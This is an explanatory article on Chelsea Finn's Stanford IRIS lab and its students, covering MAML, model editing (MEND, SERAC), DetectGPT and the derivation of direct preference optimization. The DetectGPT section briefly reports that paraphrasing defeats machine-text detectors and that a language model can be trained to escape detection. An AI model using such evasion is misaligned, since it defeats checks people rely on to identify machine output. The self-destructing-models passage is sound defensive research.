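# Chelsea Finn's influence through the Stanford IRIS lab and its students

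## Finn, the IRIS lab and learning to learn

Chelsea Finn is an American computer scientist and assistant professor at Stanford University, where she runs a robot learning group called IRIS (Intelligence through Robotic Interaction at Scale). The lab says it studies how "robots and other agents" can become broadly intelligent through learning and interaction. Several of its doctoral students also worked on language models. Eric Mitchell developed ways to edit what a trained model has learned and to detect machine-written text. Mitchell, Rafael Rafailov and Archit Sharma are the first three names on the paper that introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training language models on human preferences. DPO was widely adopted by researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It is not obvious how much of this work goes back to Finn, since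 her own best-known contribution is older and on a different subject, training a network so that it learns new tasks quickly.

### Career and lab

Finn finished a bachelor's degree at MIT in 2014 and a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018, under the roboticists Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel. In 2016 she and Levine were joint first authors of a paper that trained one neural network to convert camera images directly into motor commands. She also worked on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from demonstrations, and wrote a workshop paper on it with Paul Christiano, later a leading alignment researcher. Her thesis, *Learning to Learn with Gradients*, won the Association for Computing Machinery's dissertation award, which goes to one dissertation a year worldwide. Finn's CV lists her as a research scientist at Google from 2018 to 2024, overlapping with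 the Stanford post she took up in 2019. In 2024 she co-founded Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose models for controlling robots. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, put the valuation under discussion that October at about $20 billion.

People often join the lab early. Finn's CV lists 22 people under doctoral research, and seven of them also appear as her undergraduate or master's researchers. Annie Chen, Kyle Hsu, Annie Xie and Tianhe Yu were undergraduates, and Frederik Ebert, Moo Jin Kim and Rafailov were master's students. Yu was already Finn's co-author in 2017, when Finn was still a doctoral student. Ebert is on the doctoral list but took his doctorate at Berkeley, not Stanford.

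The CV names no co-advisers, but its publication list shows that Finn's students also worked with other senior researchers. Christopher Manning, a Stanford specialist in language processing, is on Mitchell's main language-model papers. Stefano Ermon, another Stanford professor, is on the DPO paper and later work with Rafailov, and Jiajun Wu is on several of Hsu's papers. A result credited to "Finn's lab" usually involved two or three senior researchers.

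Finn also reaches students outside the lab through her teaching. She taught CS330, a graduate course on multi-task and meta-learning, every autumn from 2019 to 2023, and her page lists CS224R, on deep reinforcement learning, for the springs of 2023, 2025 and 2026. Lab members have worked as teaching assistants, as Hsu did for CS330 in 2021 and Yoonho Lee did in 2023. Since 2017 Finn has also co-organised a mentoring programme that brings undergraduates from underrepresented groups into AI research. The programme grew to cover Berkeley, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

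The Stanford IRIS lab lists 14 former doctoral students, most of whom took the lab's methods into companies. Five are at Google or Google DeepMind (Yu, Xie, Sharma, Allan Zhou and Evan Liu), and three founded companies (Ebert, Alexander Khazatsky and Tony Zhao). Mitchell went to OpenAI, Rafailov to Thinking Machines, Suraj Nair to Toyota Research Institute, Kaylee Burns to Waymo and Hsu to Tesla. The list gives no destination for Zipeng Fu. Liu, whom the list still places at the start-up Generally Intelligent, now works on Gemini models at Google DeepMind. Other entries may also be out of date, so the tally is a better guide to where people first went than to where they all are in December 2026. None of the 14 has a listed university post. The one professor among the lab's alumni, Huaxiu Yao at the University of North Carolina, was a postdoctoral researcher in the lab, not a doctoral student.

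### Gradient steps, fine-tuning and MAML

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers written together as θ. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the network does on some data. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a gradient step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

where α is the step size. Training from scratch takes a great many such steps. Fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned from one body of data and takes further steps on a smaller one. With only one or five examples of a new task, ordinary fine-tuning tends to fail, because the network fits those few examples and gets everything else wrong.

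Meta-learning, or learning to learn, trains a system on many tasks so that the next one needs little data. Earlier methods often did this with a second network that learned how to update the first. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept ordinary gradient descent and learned only the place where it starts. They called the method MAML. It is "model-agnostic" because it works with any model that gradient descent can train. One round goes as follows:

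1. Draw a batch of tasks, for example several different sets of five kinds of object to tell apart.
2. For each task i, take a few examples and make the inner update, θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ). Every task starts from the same θ and ends with its own θᵢ′.
3. Measure the loss of each θᵢ′ on fresh examples from the same task.
4. Make the outer update, which moves the shared starting point so as to reduce the sum of those losses: θ ← θ − β∇Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′), with β a second step size.

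Training then discards the adapted parameters and begins the next round from the new θ. The outer gradient is taken with respect to the starting parameters, but the loss is computed from the adapted ones, so the calculation has to pass back through the inner step. Because that step already contains a gradient, differentiating through it requires second derivatives.

An example with one parameter, θ, and two tasks shows the benefit of this. Task A has the loss ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Task B has the loss ½·9(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1 and has nine times the curvature. The inner step size is 0.1.

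Ordinary joint training minimises the sum of the two losses before any task-specific step. The derivative of that sum, θ + 9(θ − 1), is zero at θ = 0.9, close to B's optimum because the same error produces a larger loss on B. MAML minimises the sum of the losses after a separate gradient step on each task. On A, the step moves θ to 0.9θ, where the loss is 0.405θ². On B, the gradient is 9(θ − 1), so the step removes nine tenths of the distance to 1 and leaves a loss of 0.045(θ − 1)². This sum is lowest where its derivative, 0.81θ + 0.09(θ − 1), is zero, which is at θ = 0.1.

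| Starting point | Summed loss before the step | A after the step | B after the step | Summed loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.9 (joint training) | 0.45 | 0.328 | 0.0005 | 0.33 |
| θ = 0.1 (MAML) | 3.65 | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.04 |

MAML's starting point is about eight times worse before adaptation. It does better after it because one gradient step covers 90% of the distance to the optimum on B but only 10% on A. It therefore helps to start near A's optimum and let the gradient step cover most of the distance to B's.

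### What the 2017 experiments found

Finn and colleagues began with a problem only slightly more complicated than this one. Each task was a sine wave with its own height and phase, and the network had to reproduce the curve from a handful of points. A network trained on all the waves together could not adapt, because the waves have different values at the same input and their average is of little use. The MAML network adapted from five points. Even when all five lay in one half of the range, it drew the other half roughly correctly, so it had learned that the curves were periodic.

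MAML became known for its results in few-shot image classification. On MiniImagenet, a benchmark of small photographs, a network had to sort pictures into five classes it had never seen. With one labelled example per class, MAML reached 48.7% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for the best earlier method tested, 28.9% for a fine-tuning baseline and 20% for guessing. With five examples per class, MAML, the earlier method and the baseline reached 63.1%, 60.6% and 49.8% respectively. The margin was much smaller on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, where MAML scored 98.7% against 98.4% with five classes and one example of each. Finn and colleagues also used MAML in reinforcement learning, where simulated animals learned to run in a new direction or at a new speed after one or a few gradient steps. The specialised image classifiers could not easily do this, and MAML's breadth was probably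 as attractive as its accuracy.

In a side result that has held up well, they left out the second derivatives, which made the network computation about a third faster and hardly changed accuracy on MiniImagenet (48.1% with one example, 63.2% with five). They offered the partial explanation that networks of this type are almost linear over short distances, so there is little curvature to account for. The shortcut can give worse results when curvature differs between tasks. In the two-task example, it would settle at θ = 0.5, with a summed loss of 0.11 after the step, which is better than joint training but worse than full MAML.

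### Whether MAML learns quickly or starts with good features

MAML's appeal rested on the idea that it prepares a network to change quickly. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested this against the possibility that the starting point already contains features good enough for any of the tasks and the inner step does very little. They trained networks with MAML, then froze every layer except the last at test time. Accuracy on MiniImagenet fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The internal representations before and after adaptation were also nearly identical in all layers but the last.

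They then dropped the inner update for every layer except the last during training as well. This version, which they called ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), scored 46.7% and 61.5% and ran about four times as fast at test time. They could also remove the last layer and classify each new picture by its similarity to the labelled ones, with no real loss of accuracy.

This is strong evidence about the inner loop but weaker evidence against MAML as a whole. When Raghu and colleagues compared features from different training methods in the same similarity test, features from MAML gave 48.4% accuracy with one example, those from ordinary classification training 39.7%, and random, untrained features 32.9%. Training across tasks was therefore useful, even though it didn't teach the network to change fast. Finn and her co-authors had half expected this in the 2017 paper, where they wrote that good shared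 features might need only slight fine-tuning, "primarily modifying the top layer weights". Raghu and colleagues thank Finn for her feedback in the 2019 study's acknowledgements.

There were two direct replies. In *BOIL*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) reversed ANIL by freezing the final layer in the inner loop and letting only the rest of the network adapt, which forces the features to change. With five examples per class, this raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.5% on MiniImagenet and from 53.2% to 75.2% on a set of car models. It also helped when the test tasks came from another domain, with a network trained on birds and tested on cars getting 47.3%, against 41.2% for MAML. Oh and colleagues acknowledged that their settings suited BOIL better than MAML, but reported that BOIL stayed ahead when each method had its best settings.

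Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, kept the algorithm but changed the tasks. They built artificial regression problems in which most of the variation was in the early layers, so that a fixed set of features could not be enough. On a scale where 0 means no change in representation, MAML's features moved by 0.36 on these problems with 200 training tasks, compared with about 0.1 on MiniImagenet. In a separate test with an unlimited supply of tasks, based on the sine waves of the 2017 paper, they moved by 0.44. These results suggest that MAML reuses features when the benchmark's tasks allow it. But Miranda and colleagues also found that going from one inner step to 32 neither changed the features further nor improved the results, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a network that keeps learning.

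Plain pre-training was the more damaging challenge. By 2020 several groups had shown that a network trained once on ordinary classification, with its features then held fixed, could beat many elaborate meta-learning methods on the standard few-shot tests. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) compared the two using the same architecture and optimiser, and found that pre-training did better on average when the data had little diversity and MAML did better when it had a lot. That leaves MAML a real use, but a small one given that Finn and colleagues had hoped it would help make "multitask initialization a standard ingredient in deep learning".

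### Learning from the prompt

Large language models then made the question less pressing. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its model GPT-3, described putting worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, into the model's input and letting it continue the pattern, with no change to its parameters. The paper explained this method, called in-context learning, in terms of meta-learning, with training on a huge body of text as the outer loop and reading the examples in the prompt as the inner loop. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. These gains are small, but a more important result was that, averaged over 42 benchmarks, performance with examples rose faster with model size than performance without them.

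For most users, prompting a language model was more practical than using MAML. MAML requires well-chosen training tasks, a computationally intensive outer loop, and a new set of adapted parameters for each task, while a language model requires only a prompt and uses the same frozen parameters for everyone. The idea behind meta-learning fared better than the method. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), for example, explains in-context learning as memory-based meta-learning, in which a network trained on many tasks infers from its input which one it now faces.

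Finn's own course followed the change. In autumn 2021, Stanford's *CS 330* had a lecture on "black-box" meta-learning, in which a network takes in the examples and adapts without any gradient step. In Stanford's *CS 330* (2022), the lecture's title was "Black-box meta-learning & in-context learning", and an attendee's notes on the 2023 lecture, Quaedvlieg's *CS-330 Lecture 3*, include GPT-3 as a case study. Stanford's *CS 330* (2023) still gave MAML a lecture, a tutorial and a homework assignment. Finn's page lists no later run of the course.

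Researchers still use MAML. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) applies MAML's two loops to a language model so that fine-tuning on a piece of text has the same effect as putting that text in the prompt. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) applies MAML to reinforcement learning, as the 2017 paper did, and adds written task descriptions that adjust the model's parameters. These are specialist uses, and most people in 2026 use other methods to get a model to do something new.

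### What Finn has said about reliability and robots

MAML assumes that new tasks resemble the training tasks. Finn has often spoken about what happens when this assumption fails, a problem researchers call distribution shift, including in several talks in 2021 and 2022. In February 2023 she gave a talk on it at Harvard's Kempner Institute, *Neural Networks Make Stuff Up. What Should We Do About It?* (2023). Its abstract says that networks in unfamiliar situations "make up answers or misunderstand the context", which carries considerable risks when the models deal with real people. By September the talk had become WiDS Worldwide's *Language Models Make Stuff Up. What Should We Do About It?* (2023), with the same diagnosis and language models as the named example. Both abstracts present the harm as unreliability, and neither mentions models that pursue goals of their own, the central worry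 in much alignment research.

Her fellowship from AI2050, a programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, is on the same theme. It comes under the heading "assurance". The hypothesis, according to Schmidt Sciences' profile *Chelsea Finn*, is that a model could become more robust if, besides its training data, it received small amounts of correction aimed at its underlying "misconceptions", much as a teacher corrects a pupil. (The profile dates the fellowship to 2023, her CV to 2024.) One result is Clarify, a 2024 system by Lee, Finn and others that uses corrections in ordinary language to make a model more robust.

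In July 2024 Finn gave a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning called "What Robots Have Taught Me About Machine Learning". In an earlier interview, Imbue's *Chelsea Finn, Stanford* (2022), she discussed what robotics and the rest of machine learning could learn from each other. She argued that the rest of machine learning had succeeded with large amounts of real data, so robotics should try to do the same. She was much less hopeful about borrowing the models. "I don't think language models will help us solve robotics," she told Imbue, because people do not describe in conversation how to tie a shoe and no Wikipedia article covers low-level motor skills. She was objecting specifically to language as a source of motor control. By 2025 she had nonetheless adopted much of the language modellers' vocabulary in her talks. Her invited talk at a robot-learning workshop that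 year was on "Data-Driven Pre-Training and Post-Training for Robot Foundation Models".

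## Eric Mitchell's work on editing models and detecting their text

Eric Mitchell used the idea of learning to learn in his work on language models. Finn and Christopher Manning jointly advised him at Stanford, and he has described his aim as making the knowledge in neural networks easier to reuse and update. A language model trained in 2019, for instance, may still name Theresa May as Britain's prime minister after Boris Johnson has replaced her. Model editing means changing a trained model's answers on a particular matter while leaving its other behaviour as it was, which would let the model's owner correct the error without paying for a new training run.

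### Why fine-tuning on one fact fails

In *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), Mitchell, Lin and colleagues explained why the obvious remedy, fine-tuning the model on the corrected answer, tends to go wrong. A good edit must change the answer to the question itself and to its rewordings ("Who is the UK PM?"), but not to unrelated questions. A single example only provides the answer to one question. Many weight changes would make "Boris Johnson" the most likely answer to it, and the loss doesn't favour those that also carry over to rewordings or leave answers to unrelated questions unchanged.

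The damage was worst in small models. On distilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, fine-tuning produced the wanted text in 29% of tests and clearly worsened the model's predictions of other text. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, it succeeded in 80% of tests. Mitchell and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for changed behaviour on unrelated text. This reduced the damage, but the success rate fell to 17% on distilGPT-2 and 36% on GPT-J.

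### MEND: learning to correct the gradient

Their own method, MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), computes the ordinary fine-tuning gradient and passes it through a small editor network, which turns it into a more targeted weight change. The main obstacle is the gradient's size. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, and its gradient has as many entries. Even a simple linear editor working on the whole gradient would need about 137 billion parameters, over ten times as many as the largest model they edited.

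The gradient for one example contains far less information than this suggests. The layer multiplies its input vector u by a weight matrix W, so that output i is zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼuⱼ. The weight Wᵢⱼ can affect the loss L only through zᵢ, and its effect on zᵢ is proportional to uⱼ. If δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to zᵢ, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢuⱼ, or for the whole matrix, ∇L = δuᵀ.

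If u = (1, 2) and δ = (3, −1), the gradient's rows are (3, 6) and (−1, −2), both multiples of u. In the large layer, two 4,096-number vectors determine the entire gradient, so the editor needs 8,192 numbers as input instead of 16.8 million. Each token (a word or piece of a word) in a sentence contributes its own pair of vectors. MEND transforms the pairs separately and adds up the results.

The editor takes u and δ and returns altered versions, ũ and δ̃. The new weights are W − αδ̃ũᵀ, where α is a learned step size. At the start of training the editor returns its input unchanged, so its first edits are ordinary gradient steps. It then learns to improve on them from a large set of practice edits. Each comes with a reworded question x′, the answer y′ it should now receive, and an unrelated input x₀. After each practice edit, training adjusts the editor to reduce

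0.1 × [−log p_edited(y′ | x′)] + KL(p_original(· | x₀) ‖ p_edited(· | x₀)).

The first term is small when the edited model gives the new answer to the reworded question. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is small when the model's predictions for the unrelated input barely change. As in MAML, the loss is measured after a gradient step. But MEND trains only the editor and leaves the model's starting weights fixed, so it needs no second derivatives. Mitchell and colleagues could train an editor for a model of more than 10 billion parameters on one graphics processor in under a day.

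On GPT-J, MEND succeeded in 88% of tests and harmed performance on other text about a quarter as much as fine-tuning did. On the largest model, the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, it beat fine-tuning by only 89% to 87%. KnowledgeEditor, an earlier trained editor, succeeded in at most 4% of tests on models of this size. Another earlier method, Editable Neural Networks, used MAML directly to find weights that are easy to edit. It beat MEND on distilGPT-2 (93% to 86%) but needed too much memory for the large models.

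MEND could also apply several edits at once by summing their weight changes, though success fell from 98% for one edit to 89% for 25 and 67% for 125. (The 89% comes from the paper's table; its text gives 96%.) Some edits also changed answers they should have left alone. After Mitchell and colleagues edited a model to name Opel as the maker of the Astra, it also named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. The unrelated inputs used in training were probably too easy, because they seldom resembled the edited fact.

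A comparison in the paper's appendix suggested a different approach. A simple lookup table, which stored each edit and returned its answer when a new question was similar enough, did as well as MEND on standard question answering. It failed on harder questions and on free text, where similarity poorly predicted whether an edit applied.

### SERAC: leaving the weights alone

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, developed the lookup table into a system called SERAC. It leaves the original model untouched and adds three parts:

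- a memory that holds the edits as plain text;
- a scope classifier, which estimates the probability that a new input falls under a given edit;
- a small "counterfactual" language model, which answers the input on the assumption that the edit is true.

For each new input, the classifier finds the most relevant edit in the memory and estimates the probability that it applies. If that probability is at least one half, the counterfactual model answers using the edit. Otherwise the original model answers. The two added networks are trained separately by supervised learning, and neither needs access to the original model's weights. The same SERAC editor therefore worked on T5 models of several sizes, whereas MEND needs a new editor for each model.

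Mitchell and colleagues compared the systems on ten simultaneous edits, or five in the dialogue test. They scored success from 0 to 1. They measured damage as the share of answers outside the edits' scope that changed, except in the dialogue test, where they used a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Test | MEND success | SERAC success | MEND damage | SERAC damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
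| Questions that follow from the edit | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Fact-checking | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Changing a chatbot's opinion of a topic | 0.49 | 0.99 | 2.15 | 0 |

With 75 edits, SERAC did almost as well as with one, while MEND's damage exceeded its success. MEND did much worse than in the 2021 paper, partly because that paper counted only lost accuracy as damage, while this one counted every changed answer.

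SERAC's weak point was the classifier. In fact-checking, it correctly rejected only 71% of the claims that resembled an edit but did not fall under it. SERAC also needs a set of example edits for training, and its memory grows with every correction. A deeper limitation is that the original model never learns the new fact. A smaller model answers in its place, which limits the quality of the answer. Mitchell and colleagues tried putting the retrieved edit in the original model's prompt instead, but success on the harder questions was only 28%, as the T5 model they used made little use of the edit.

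### How model editing has fared since

Other researchers continued to change weights, but without first training an editor. ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), by Kevin Meng and colleagues, locate the parameters that seem to hold a fact and change them directly. MEMIT does this for many facts at once. Both became standard points of comparison, and by 2025 papers in the field routinely reported success rates near 100%.

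In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that much of this success came from how researchers tested the models. The usual test fed the model the correct preceding words as it answered, and cut its answer off at the length of the correct one. When asked to name the first woman nominated to India's upper house, one edited model gave the intended answer, "Mary Kom", but then continued into a sentence about boxing at the Olympics, which the usual test would have cut off. When Yang and colleagues let models answer freely, average success for six methods on a Llama 2 model was 38.5%, against about 96% under the usual test. MEND's success rate fell from 94% to 33%.

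Results were even worse for successive edits. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, MEND's success rate was zero even under the lenient test, probably because its editor learned to correct one particular set of weights and each edit moves the model further from them. ROME and MEMIT were also close to zero. The best method, at 40.5%, was a form of fine-tuning, which the field had long treated as the weak baseline.

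Several of the same researchers then asked why fine-tuning had looked so poor. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) pointed out that earlier comparisons had trained on each fact until the model memorised it before moving on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Going through the whole list repeatedly, as in ordinary training, raised success on 1,000 facts from 75.3% to 99.7% for one Llama 3 model. With larger batches and a well-chosen layer, they put 100,000 facts into a 72-billion-parameter model. It gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, but only 57.6% when the question was reworded, and its average score on general tests fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

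This does not contradict Mitchell's finding about a single fact, since the improved method trains on many facts together. Adding a new fact means training again on the accumulated list, but that took less than a second per edit in their tests, and corrections seldom have to be made strictly one at a time. This leaves much less practical reason to train a separate editor.

A harder problem is getting a model to reason with its new knowledge. The MEND paper had already raised this problem, with the example of whether a model that learns Boris Johnson is prime minister also knows that he is not a private citizen. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) measured it on a small Llama model. After a MEND edit, the model answered 64.5% of questions correctly when the answer appeared word for word in the new fact, but only 8.2% when it did not, compared with 9.2% for the unedited model. Liu and colleagues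 kept MEND's design but trained the editor on questions that follow from a fact instead of rewordings of it, which raised accuracy on these harder questions to 22.4%. Putting the fact in the unedited model's prompt also gave 22.4%. On a second test, their method scored 64.0% with the kinds of people, places and relations it had trained on and 17.7% with entirely new ones, so it had learned something narrower than reasoning from new facts in general.

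Methods built for long sequences of edits have improved a good deal. In *MEMOIR* (2025), the method of that name recalled 87% of 15,000 edits to a Llama 3 model, while AlphaEdit, a well-known successor to ROME and MEMIT, recalled 2%. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reported stable results up to 10,000 edits on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In November 2026, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* found that the choice of method still matters at that length. Editors designed to make successive edits give the same result as one large batch kept the model's general abilities intact, while others that also took account of past edits could deteriorate after several thousand edits.

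Some of the more durable editors retain a step from MEND, which rescaled its inputs to a common range because their sizes could differ by several orders of magnitude. Without this step, MEND's success on distilGPT-2 dropped from 86% to 2%. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this normalization step in a family of editors that includes MEND. The newer editors keep updating the averages used for rescaling as edits arrive, whereas MEND computed them once from its training edits. Performance collapsed when Ma and colleagues removed the step. With it, early edits made later ones more successful by improving those averages.

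Even a successful edit may not last. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) fine-tuned edited models on unrelated data and found that this weakened the edits, with a few exceptions. A company that corrects a model and later trains it further would have to recheck its corrections.

### Self-destructing models

Mitchell also used meta-learning to make a model harder to change. Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it for a harmful purpose. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, including Finn and Manning, tried to make that harder. Their inner loop simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model on the harmful task. The outer loop adjusts the model's starting weights so that the attacker does badly, while keeping performance on a permitted task. In effect this is MAML with the goal reversed for one task. They tested it on BERT-tiny, a very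 small language model, using short professional biographies with gender-neutral pronouns. The permitted task was identifying a person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying their gender. Even after 50 attempts to find the best fine-tuning settings, an attacker did no better on gender than with a randomly initialised network, and the model could still identify professions. An older method, which removes information about gender without simulating the attacker's fine-tuning, gave no protection. The result is a proof of concept on one pair of tasks. The developer must know the harmful task in advance and have data for it, and Henderson and colleagues did not test attackers who use other ways of adapting a model or who have plenty of data.

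### DetectGPT

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Mitchell turned to distinguishing machine-written text from human writing. Most detectors were networks trained on examples of both, and they tended to fail on text about unfamiliar topics or from new language models. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead used the language model suspected of writing the text, with no further training.

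A language model assigns a probability to any passage. A simple detector flags passages with a high probability, but plain human prose on a common subject can score highly too. DetectGPT makes small changes to the passage and checks whether its probability falls. A model tends to produce wordings that it assigns a higher probability than the close alternatives, so almost any change makes its own text less probable, while changes to human text may raise or lower the probability.

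Here is an invented example with four rewordings of each passage:

| | Original | Rewordings | Average of rewordings | Drop | Drop ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine text | −210 | −221, −217, −224, −218 | −220 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Human text | −200 | −195, −206, −203, −200 | −201 | 1 | 0.2 |

The human passage is more probable, so the simple detector would pick the wrong one. DetectGPT picks the machine text because its log-probability drops more when it is reworded. Dividing the drop by the standard deviation of the rewordings' scores adjusts for passages whose probability is sensitive to any change, and this improved detection slightly in the experiments. Machine text tends to sit near a peak of the model's log-probability, and the average drop estimates how sharply the log-probability curves downwards around it.

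A second language model, T5, rewords each passage by blanking out two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are gone, then filling the gaps with plausible alternatives. Detection accuracy kept improving up to about 100 rewordings per passage.

Mitchell and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random machine-written text ranks above a random human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On news articles from five language models, DetectGPT averaged 0.97, compared with 0.87 for the best earlier method that needed no training. The margin was smaller on Wikipedia paragraphs (0.92 against 0.87) and almost zero on short stories (0.97 against 0.96). On text from two much larger models, GPT-3 and Jurassic-2, DetectGPT averaged 0.83, about the same as a detector trained on millions of examples (0.82). Trained detectors matched or beat DetectGPT on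 English news but failed on German.

DetectGPT still worked after some revision, and its score stayed above 0.8 when another model had replaced nearly a quarter of the machine text. But it works best when the user knows which model may have written a passage and can obtain that model's probabilities, which ChatGPT did not provide in 2023. Scoring with a different model gave worse results. DetectGPT is also slow because it needs dozens of rewordings of every passage. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) still used curvature but replaced the scoring of whole reworded passages with a faster calculation from conditional probabilities.

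Deliberate evasion is the more serious difficulty. Mitchell and colleagues cited two other groups who had already shown that paraphrasing defeats detectors. In 2024, members of Finn's lab, including Mitchell, reported that a language model can be trained to escape detection. The 2023 scores therefore cannot be used to judge accuracy in 2025 or 2026, when the models are different and writers have had time to adapt. A high AUROC also does not establish that a detector is safe to use on students, because it does not give the share of honest work that a particular cut-off would flag.

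### After Stanford

Mitchell, whom the IRIS Lab lists as a research scientist at OpenAI, has continued to publish with Finn. He has 23 publications in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers. The latest is a 2026 conference paper on adapting language models to individual users' preferences, and his co-authors include Finn, Sharma and Hsu.

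## Direct preference optimization and what its authors did next

Mitchell's most widely used work is a method he developed with Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and colleagues. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train a language model on human preferences without reinforcement learning, which had been the hardest part of turning a text predictor into an assistant.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

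The established procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. The model learns to imitate good answers to a range of prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes two answers to each prompt and people pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that fits these choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model towards higher scores.

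The reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data, so the third step includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from the end of the first step. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is expensive, because it involves several large networks and the model has to keep generating text during training. It is also often unstable.

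### Deriving the DPO loss

The best possible model for this objective has a known formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy π* multiplies each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over β, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. If the only two possible answers start at 50% each, have rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 0.5, the better one ends up at 88%. No model does better, because the objective equals −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*.

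The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

They then put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons that RLHF commonly uses to fit the reward model. It gives the probability that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l as σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) is the same in both rewards and cancels. For a model π_θ in training, this leaves the loss

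L = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) computes its loss from the probabilities that the model and its reference copy assign to each response. A single round of supervised training on the preference pairs replaces the reward-model training and reinforcement learning steps of RLHF. The log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, multiplied by a constant β, acts as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that restricting the reward to this form loses no generality, since any reward function has an equivalent in this form that predicts the same preferences and leads to the same best model.

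Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer e (about 2.7) times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer less probable by the same factor. The log-ratios are then +1 and −1. The table compares this pair with three others.

| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Preference probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
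| +1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.598 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.798 |
| −4 | −6 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.598 |

The size of each update is proportional to one minus the preference probability, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly count for more. Without this weighting, the model could degenerate. The second and last rows have the same loss, although both answers are much less probable in the last row, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Several later criticisms of DPO are based on this property.

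### The three experiments of 2023

In the first experiment, GPT-2-large was trained to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier chose the preferred continuation in each pair. Because the classifier was the true reward, Rafailov and colleagues could measure how much reward each method gained for a given distance from the reference model. Over 22 training runs, DPO gained the most at every distance. It also beat a version of PPO that had access to the true reward, so PPO's problem here was the optimization and not a faulty reward model.

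In the second experiment, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best setting. On news articles, which neither had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%. Human judges who compared the two directly on Reddit posts preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when asked for the better and more concise summary, but 47% when the prompt did not mention concision, because it tended to pick longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

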